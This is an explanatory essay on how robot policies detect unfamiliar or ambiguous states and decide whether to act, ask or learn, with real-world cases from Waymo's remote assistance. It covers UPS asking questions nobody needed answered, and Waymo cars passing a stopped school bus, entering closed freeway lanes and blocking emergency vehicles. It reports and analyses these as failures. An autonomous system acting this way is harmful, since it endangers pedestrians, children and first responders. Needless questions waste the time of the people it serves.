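$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\Vert\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\big\rVert^2\,ds$$

Here *s* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk), and *x<sub>s</sub>* is a partly formed chunk on the first policy's path. The program generates a chunk with one policy and checks at each stage how differently the other policy would have changed it.

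This removes the effect of a choice that both policies have learned. If both go left half the time and right the other half, their velocity fields can be identical, so the disagreement is zero even though the samples scatter. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, they disagree strongly, although each has zero entropy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitation agent relied on the same kind of disagreement.

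Across tests in simulation and on a real arm, the measure predicted failures with an average balanced accuracy of 0.72. The best existing method, logpZO, reached 0.64, and FIPER's entropy score alone reached 0.61. Much of the difference came from the measure's lower false alarm rate, which was 19%, compared with 42% for logpZO and 46% for FIPER's novelty score. The main comparison did not test FIPER's two scores in combination.

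Disagreement also tracked task difficulty better than action entropy did. For each of three policies, the researchers ranked ten simulated household tasks by uncertainty and compared the ranking with the failure rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the policy always failed more often on tasks with higher uncertainty. The correlations were 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for disagreement, and 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29 for action entropy. The negative figure means that the third policy tended to succeed more often on tasks where its actions were more scattered.

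If disagreement reflects missing knowledge, demonstrations should help most where it is high. Römer and colleagues used disagreement to choose which tasks a person should demonstrate to a real arm. After 150 demonstrations, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative.

Running a second policy made each chunk take about half as long again to generate. Comparing the two policies at one stage of a single chunk, instead of at four stages of eight chunks, cut the extra time to 19% but lowered accuracy on the real tasks from 0.73 to 0.70. Replacing the second trained policy with a copy of the first that had small random changes to its weights gave 17% extra time and an accuracy of 0.68. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) also estimates epistemic uncertainty, for policies that are already trained. On nine simulated tasks outside the policy's training set, it predicted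 failure with an accuracy of 0.79, but its correct warnings came on average 47% of the way through the longest run.

Disagreement between policies measures how unfamiliar a state is, but not how ambiguous it is. For the warehouse robot that can't detect handles, two policies can agree that each grip is right half the time. If the robot relies only on disagreement, it will then pick a grip at random without asking for help.

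## A robot arm that asks a question or asks to be taught

Demonstrations of how to grip an object can conflict because both grips work equally well, or because the right grip depends on a handle that the robot can't detect. Picking a grip at random is sensible only in the first case, so knowing that a state is ambiguous isn't enough to determine what help the robot needs, or whether it needs any.

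### Three causes of conflicting labels

Suppose the warehouse teacher has lifted 100 boxes of about 10 kg and the labels disagree. Noise is one possible cause. If the teacher meant to use two hands every time but occasionally slipped, there might be 97 labels for two hands and 3 for one. More examples will make the intended grip clear despite the slips. A noisy scale causes similar conflicts near the weight where the teacher changes grip. More examples locate that weight more precisely, but any single reading close to it remains uncertain.

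Another cause is missing information, as when the robot can't detect the handle. The labels might then split 50 to 50, and the robot needs a better sensor or an answer to a question such as "Does this box have a handle?"

The labels may also split 50-50 because both grips are equally good and the teacher picks one arbitrarily, in which case the robot doesn't need help.

Counting labels can reveal occasional slips, but it can't show whether the teacher's choices vary because the robot is missing information or because both grips are equally good. Trying grips at random would show which, since a random grip would always work if both were equally good and would fail about half the time if the right grip depended on the handle. But the demonstrations contain only the teacher's own choices, which all succeeded. Chernova notes that inconsistent demonstrations look the same to the robot whatever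 caused them.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies robots that infer a person's preferences from demonstrations. If someone carries a cup at many different heights while demonstrating a task, they may not care about height or may not have been paying attention to it. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone. The paper's system, ASQ, asks a plain-language question that draws the person's attention to the feature in doubt. In a study with a physical robot, explanations focused on such features led to a better match with people's preferences than other kinds of feedback did.

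### Passing an obstacle on either side

To stop a robot asking for help every time it meets an obstacle with free space on both sides, Chernova and Veloso (2008) wrote an algorithm that adds *option classes*, which are temporary labels such as "left or right" that stand for a choice between actions. It works as follows:

1. After each retraining, the program collects the demonstrations that the classifier can't classify with high confidence.
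2. It links any two of these that lie within 1.5 times the average nearest-neighbour distance, so that linked demonstrations form clusters.
3. If a cluster has more than three demonstrations and at least two different actions, the program gives them all the same option label and retrains the classifier.
4. When a new state falls into an option class, the robot draws one of its actions at random, weighted by how often the teacher chose each.
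5. The program then restores the original labels and repeats the search at the next retraining, so an option class that came from too few examples can dissolve.

Chernova tested this with the humanoid robot QRIO, which had to walk round a coloured post. Its state was its position relative to the post, measured by a noisy camera system, and it could step forward, left or right. Conflict came partly from the choice of side. The teacher could also start to turn at many different distances from the post, so stepping forward was often as good as stepping aside. Once the robot had moved to one side, however, it had to keep going that way.

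The teacher recorded 50 walks, and the program learned from them 20 times in random order. With option classes, 90% of the resulting policies were complete, meaning that no region of low confidence remained, compared with 20% without them. Option classes also reduced the average number of demonstrations from 100 to 67, mostly because the robot asked for fewer where the labels conflicted (15, down from 43 with the original algorithm).

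The method assumes that every action the teacher demonstrated in such a region is acceptable. This was true around the post. But if the warehouse robot used option classes, it would eventually create a "one hand or two" class for boxes of about 10 kg, stop asking about handles, and grip about half of those boxes wrongly. The algorithm chooses at random instead of asking, so a designer has to know beforehand that the choices are harmless.

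### Looking before asking

A robot can find some missing information in the scene, but some is known only to the user. The robot can move its camera to see a handle on the far side of a box. But if a user asks for "the medicine" and there are several kinds on the table, moving the camera won't show which one they want.

In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) built a robot arm that distinguishes the two. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and produces text, chooses between moving the arm's camera, asking the user and selecting an object. They compared it with two versions that could ask questions but couldn't move the camera first, and with one that did neither.

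In nine tabletop scenes, the arm that could look and ask found the right object every time. The versions that could only ask found it when it was already in view, because the user's answers made up for labels that the camera couldn't read. They failed in the two scenes where the object was out of view, since they could only ask about things they had already detected. Moving the camera also improved the questions, because the robot could read the packets and ask about medicines by name instead of describing the patterns on the boxes. Each method had only one trial per scene, so the results illustrate the difference between asking alone and looking as well, but don't measure how often it matters.

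### KnowNo and ambiguous instructions

An instruction is part of the robot's input, so it can make a state ambiguous, just as a missing sensor can. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Microwaving the metal one could start a fire.

The KnowNo system has a large language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. The options that reach a conformal threshold make up the *prediction set*. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the person the options and asks them to choose. If the model didn't list the correct step, the person can supply it.

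KnowNo can therefore cope with a missing plan, but it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it settles on. A person's answer about which bowl to pick up won't stop the gripper from dropping it. Ren and colleagues name this assumption as part of the main limitation of their guarantee. They tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a target success rate of 85%. The robot received help in 67% of trials and settled on the right plan in 87%, but it completed the task in only 76%.

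### Acting, asking or learning

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. In their method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), the options are the predicted results of movements that the robot's own policy has generated. A decision takes four steps:

1. A diffusion policy generates a chunk of movements, and a *world model*, a network trained to predict what the cameras will record after a movement, predicts the resulting images. The policy generates its next chunk from the last predicted image, and so on until the end of a phase such as grasping or placing. The program does this ten times from the same starting point.
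2. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in a sentence, for example that the robot inserts the block into the right hole.
3. The program merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above".
4. Another vision-language model estimates how probable it is that each option fits the user's instruction, and the program forms a prediction set from the options that reach the threshold.

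The contents of the set determine what the robot does next:

| Prediction set | What the robot does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out | Nothing |
| Two or more options | Asks a question | Answers in words |
| Only "none of the above" | Attempts one of the movements and asks for correction | Steers the arm by remote control |

After a question, the model rewrites the instruction to include the answer and evaluates the options again. This continues until one option is left.

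Yuan and colleagues illustrate the method with the instruction to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". The robot doesn't know whether the user is left-handed. If some of the ten movements end in the left hole and some in the right, the set should include both options, and the robot asks.

Now suppose that all ten end in the right hole. A vision-language model that scores the options directly tends to be far too confident in the only movement on offer. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list the possible meanings θ of the instruction first, and score the options *y* separately for each meaning:

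$$P(y\mid\text{outcomes, instruction})=\sum_{\theta}P(y\mid\text{outcomes},\theta)\;P(\theta\mid\text{instruction})$$

Suppose the model gives "right-handed" a probability of 0.6 and "left-handed" 0.4. For a right-handed user, it gives the right hole 0.95 and "none of the above" 0.05. For a left-handed user, it gives the right hole 0.05 and "none of the above" 0.95. Weighted by the handedness probabilities, the totals are 0.59 for the right hole and 0.41 for "none of the above". Both exceed the threshold of 0.3, so both options enter the set and the robot asks which hand the user prefers. If the answer is "right", it inserts the block. If the answer is "left", only "none of the above" remains and the robot asks to be taught through a physical demonstration.

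When a person takes over, the program records the difference between their movements and the ones the policy would have made. It trains a small *residual policy* to predict that difference and a classifier to decide when to apply the correction, leaving the original policy unchanged. In later runs, the program applies the correction to only half of the ten samples so that the robot doesn't lose what it could already do. The threshold has to be recalibrated because the mix of movements has changed.

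### What the tests measured

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on two tasks with a real arm. In one, the arm put a cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty". In the other, it inserted a block into one of two holes. The base policy for each task was trained on 100 demonstrations that covered both destinations. In a simulated task, the arm placed a nut on a peg with the nut's handle facing left or right.

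Each task had 80 cases for calibrating the threshold and 40 for testing it. Half the instructions in each group were clear and half were ambiguous. The prediction set was meant to contain every correct option in at least 85% of cases, and UPS largely met that target. When the model reasoned step by step instead of separating the possible meanings, it overestimated ambiguity so much that the robot asked a question nearly every time.

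The simulated nut task included instructions about the user's dominant hand. The instructions for the real block were all plainer, such as "Insert the purple block into one of the holes."

The experiments measured human effort as the share of steps in a run in which a person intervened. They compared UPS with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and decides when to take over, and with EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when a group of policies disagree.

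| Task | UPS | Triggered by the person | Triggered by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The ensemble asks more often partly because its policies can disagree when either movement would work. UPS compares the movements' results, so it counts two ways of grasping a cup as the same option.

The comparison with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches every run, is less clear because UPS counts a question as a single step of human effort. Suppose a run lasts 300 steps and half the runs include one question. If answering took as much effort as 20 steps of steering, UPS's rate would rise by about 0.03. UPS would still be slightly ahead of HG-DAgger on the cup task, at 0.09 against 0.10, but behind on the block task, at 0.08 against 0.06. The measure also leaves out the effort of watching, which UPS doesn't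 require, and counting it would favor UPS. Neither adjustment would close the large gap between UPS and the ensemble.

The success rates on the cup task show what each kind of help contributed. Forewarn, an earlier method, picks among sampled movements in a similar way but has no calibrated threshold and asks no questions.

| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 35% | 35% |
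| Forewarn | 80% | 50% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% |
| UPS with questions, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |
| HG-DAgger, after learning from corrections | 50% | 55% |
| EnsembleDAgger, after learning from corrections | 40% | 50% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so one trial is worth five percentage points. For clear instructions, the three steering methods are only one trial apart. For ambiguous ones, questions added three successes and learning added three more. This pattern is consistent with questions clarifying what the user means and corrections improving the robot's skill, though the numbers are small. But after learning, the robot chose a movement that failed in 4 of the 20 ambiguous trials, up from 2, and it no longer asked for correction in any of them.

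### Questions that nobody needed to answer

UPS handles missing information well, but it doesn't account for cases where several actions are equally good. For example, Yuan and colleagues count "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable" as ambiguous, even though the user has already said that any bin will do. Chernova and Veloso's option classes would let the robot pick a bin, whereas UPS is calibrated to ask.

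This follows from how the two prediction sets treat multiple correct answers. Ren and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a soda and would be happy with Coke or Sprite. KnowNo's set only has to contain at least one acceptable option, while UPS's set has to contain all of them. Yuan and colleagues chose the stricter rule so that the robot wouldn't guess at a preference the user hadn't stated. This is safer for "put the purple block into the correct hole", where only one hole may be right. To tell the two instructions apart, a robot would also have to judge whether the user cares which option it picks.

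### Incapable is not the same as unfamiliar

UPS's questions are a reasonable match for Chernova and Veloso's ambiguous states, but its requests for teaching are a poor match for their unfamiliar states. Yuan and colleagues call a case *incapable* if none of the sampled movements would do what the user asked. This depends on what the policy can do, and the scene may be entirely familiar.

Their own data show the difference. In 5 of the 20 hardware tests with clear instructions, none of the ten samples placed the object as the user had asked. If the policy had chosen each side half the time and always succeeded, this would have happened in about one test in a thousand. The policy evidently favoured one side in some scenes, or often failed on the other, despite demonstrations of both. A nearest-neighbour test would have found nothing unusual in these scenes, because they came from the same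 distribution as the calibration scenes.

Conversely, a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, such as a warehouse with a dimmed lamp. Asking to be taught would then waste the person's time, and UPS avoids this if its predictions are right.

Those predictions are the weak point in unfamiliar states. Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them are accurate. Suppose the warehouse robot used UPS and had to move the 40 kg box. Its policy would propose two-handed lifts. A world model trained on boxes of up to 17 kg would probably predict that the box rises, and the vision-language model would accurately describe that prediction. The set would contain one movement, so the robot would lift. The world model would now be over-generalising instead of the policy, and UPS has no distance test to detect this. Yuan and colleagues suggest that future work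 include the world model's own uncertainty.

Like FIPER's bound on false alarms, the 85% guarantee holds only for cases like those used in calibration, so it does not apply here. The hardware tests stayed very close to the calibration cases because Yuan and colleagues drew the instructions from the same lists. Only the scenes and the sampled movements were new.

Even a change in the proportion of ambiguous instructions can affect whether the robot asks for help. Two options can't both have a probability above one half, so the robot can ask about them only if the threshold is lower than that. With 80 calibration cases, the threshold can exclude a correct option in up to 11 of them and still meet the 85% target. If only 8 of the 80 had been ambiguous, a threshold above one half could have met the target, and the robot would never have asked a question.

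*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) similarly argues that KnowNo's guarantee doesn't hold when the domain changes, and that it covers sets of options, not the loss from the robot's actions. CATWAY instead estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The robot then executes the instruction, asks about it or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

The operator sets the losses. In Derner's example, executing an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, asking about it has a loss of 2, and asking about a clear one has a loss of 1. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, and *p* is the probability that it is clear, the robot should execute it when

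$$20(1-p)\;<\;p+2(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{18}{19}$$

If an instruction could be either clear or ambiguous, executing an ambiguous one has a loss of 5 and asking about it has none, so *p* only has to exceed 5/6. The threshold therefore depends on the alternative to a clear instruction, whereas Chow's rule had one threshold for every doubt.

UPS also lacks an option to refuse, because it treats every task the robot can't do as one a person can teach it. If the warehouse robot's arms are too weak to lift 40 kg, a person steering it by remote control can't make the lift either, so the robot should refuse.

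Derner fitted CATWAY's probabilities on household instructions, then used CATWAY unchanged for a production cell and a mobile robot. Its loss was significantly lower than that of simpler methods in all 18 household comparisons but in only 9 of 18 in the new domains, although it was never significantly worse. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The tests used written instructions and scene descriptions, and no robot moved, so they don't show whether an arm would recognise from its cameras that a box is too heavy.

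## Robotaxis that call remote staff

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis on public roads. The taxis request help from remote staff, and traffic keeps moving while a car waits for an answer.

### Advice from a distance

Ryan McNamara of Waymo explained in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey that a Waymo car contacts remote staff when it meets an "ambiguous situation" and might benefit from more context. Nobody watches the car continuously. The software passes the request to a free worker with the right training. Some requests are simple checks on whether the car is empty or clean, and others are about how to get round an obstacle. The worker answers in seconds on average, then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from any car.

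The car keeps control throughout and can reject a suggestion or delay acting on it. In one of McNamara's examples, a car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Staff can't steer the car. The closest they come is a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph. By the date of the letter, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one worker for every 43 cars, and about 34 rides an hour per worker. McNamara withheld the number of requests for help as confidential, along with Waymo's planned ratio of staff to cars. Six other companies disclosed no more than Waymo, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

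The staffing figures give only an upper limit on how many requests workers answer per ride. If each answer took 30 seconds of a worker's time, 70 people could give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or about 3.5 per ride. McNamara argues that a raw count of requests would be misleading anyway, because the car resolves the vast majority of them itself before a person answers.

Waymo has not published the rule that triggers a request either. The rule is probably not just a confidence threshold, because McNamara writes that a car may ask even when it can confidently proceed. The letter does not show whether the rule includes a measure of distance or novelty. McNamara also uses "ambiguous" in its everyday sense. Sorting Waymo's cases into unfamiliar and ambiguous states is therefore an outsider's interpretation, based on what the cars encountered and what they did.

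The cases below are also a skewed sample, since they became public because something went wrong. They can show how asking for help fails, but not how often it does.

### Dark traffic lights across San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally ask staff to confirm this first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and Waymo acknowledges that in some cases the slow answers added to the congestion.

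A single dark signal is a fairly familiar state for these cars, because Waymo had given them a rule for it. The request to confirm looks more like a question about an ambiguous state. For instance, a signal with no power might look much like a working one that the cameras can't see properly, and the two call for different actions. The number of dark signals was unfamiliar, but a test that examines only one car's state can't detect that, however good its measure of distance.

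In line with this reading, Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This adds the missing fact to the state, as a sensor for handles would for the warehouse robot. Because hundreds of cars can be unsure for the same reason, a single message about the power cut can replace hundreds of separate answers.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and found that they worked in smaller power cuts. The problem appeared only when a larger power cut occurred after the fleet had grown.

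### When requests arrive faster than answers

Waymo's figures are not public, but a calculation with illustrative numbers shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose 20 workers can answer questions about traffic lights and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, an average of 30 requests arrive each minute. If the cars ask independently of one another, about one minute in a million will have 60 or more requests.

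A power cut removes that independence, because every car that reaches a dark signal has the same reason to ask. Suppose requests jump to 60 a minute for a quarter of an hour and then return to 30. While λ requests arrive per minute and staff answer μ, the backlog *Q* after *t* minutes and the wait *W* for a car that joins the end of the queue are

$$Q=(\lambda-\mu)\,t,\qquad W=\frac{Q}{\mu}$$

| Minutes since the lights failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
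|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 3.75 minutes |
| 45 | 0 | None |

The surge lasts 15 minutes but the delays last 45, because staff who are busy three-quarters of the time on a normal day have little spare capacity to clear a queue. Doubling the staff would prevent the backlog, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Having the cars handle half of the extra cases without calling staff would also help.

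The calculation leaves out how the waiting cars affect each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may need to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they could spend their time on a car that is blocked by another whose request is fiftieth in the queue.

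A car that pauses in traffic may block a junction or an ambulance, so pausing isn't as safe there as Confidence-Based Autonomy assumed. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park, partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. Texas also introduced new regulations after incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

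The designer therefore has to decide what a car does while nobody answers. According to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to their request. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they lose their connection to staff, but the delays in San Francisco came from a shortage of people to answer. McNamara writes that a car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, but the congestion suggests that some cars decided to stay where they were.

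### A wrong answer in Austin

In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped and sent a sensible question to remote staff, but received the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. In daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

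A Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed the bus, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The car's question suited an ambiguous state because the car knew it could either wait or drive on and needed one fact to choose between them. It also asked at the right time, unlike the game agent that asked for help only after it had run past the coin. The car was stopped safely and legally while it waited for the answer, and the worker's mistake led it to break the law.

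Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified for this kind of question. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist on its own. But it depends on advice most when it is unsure about something, and it is then much less able to reject a wrong answer.

A car could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its sensors make it 90% sure that the signals are on, and that staff get 2% of such questions wrong. After one "No", the probability that the signals are on is

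$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx 0.16$$

That is too high for driving past children. If a second worker also answered "No", the probability would fall to about 0.4%, assuming the two made mistakes independently. They might not if they were looking at the same unclear picture. Asking twice would double the load on staff, so it makes sense only where a mistake could do serious harm. McNamara doesn't explain how much weight Waymo's cars give to an answer.

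The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the worker answered "No". Markey's office criticises Waymo for employing remote staff in the Philippines, but this worker was in Michigan.

Confidence-Based Autonomy assumes a reliable teacher, so it would store this wrong "No" as a label alongside its correct examples of stopped school buses. That would make similar states more ambiguous later.

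The school-bus problem involves the cars' software as well as wrong answers. A month before the Austin case, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the signals ended, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A recall of this kind usually means a software update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had failed. Most of the violations it is examining came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

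### Hidden officers and closed lanes

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026. One concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which, Claims Journal reports, a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

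Once the officer is out of sight, such a junction can look like any other, where driving on may be correct. On that reading, the state was ambiguous because it no longer included the officer, whom the car had detected a moment earlier. A car that kept a record of the officer would not need to ask a person for help. Waymo finished a software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

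The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California's motor vehicle department restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that it did so partly because three cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

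The public accounts of these freeway cases describe cars that kept driving. Claims Journal quotes Waymo as saying that a car may "enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane". None of these accounts of either recall mentions a request to remote staff. Cars may still have made requests, but if so, the requests didn't keep them out of the closed lanes.

An earlier recall suggests why a car might not ask for help. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo said its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If a car doesn't recognise a construction zone, nothing about the zone prompts the car to ask for help. The game agent similarly ran past a coin that its features may have left out. Waymo has not said whether the autumn incidents had the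 same causes.

The police manoeuvre on Highway 280 looks like a case of over-generalisation. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that officers create a "traffic break" by weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold everyone back. Hogan found it confusing the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normally right on a freeway, so a policy could choose to overtake with high confidence, as the warehouse robot chose two hands for the 40 kg box.

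Freeways also leave little time for help. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so even a quick answer could arrive after the car has entered the closed lane. The car would have to notice the closure from far away or slow down before asking, which is also risky in fast traffic.

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix for closed lanes. It has temporarily taken its cars off freeways in every city. This is novelty rejection applied to a whole type of road, since Waymo is keeping its cars out of open freeway lanes too because they can't yet reliably identify the closed ones.
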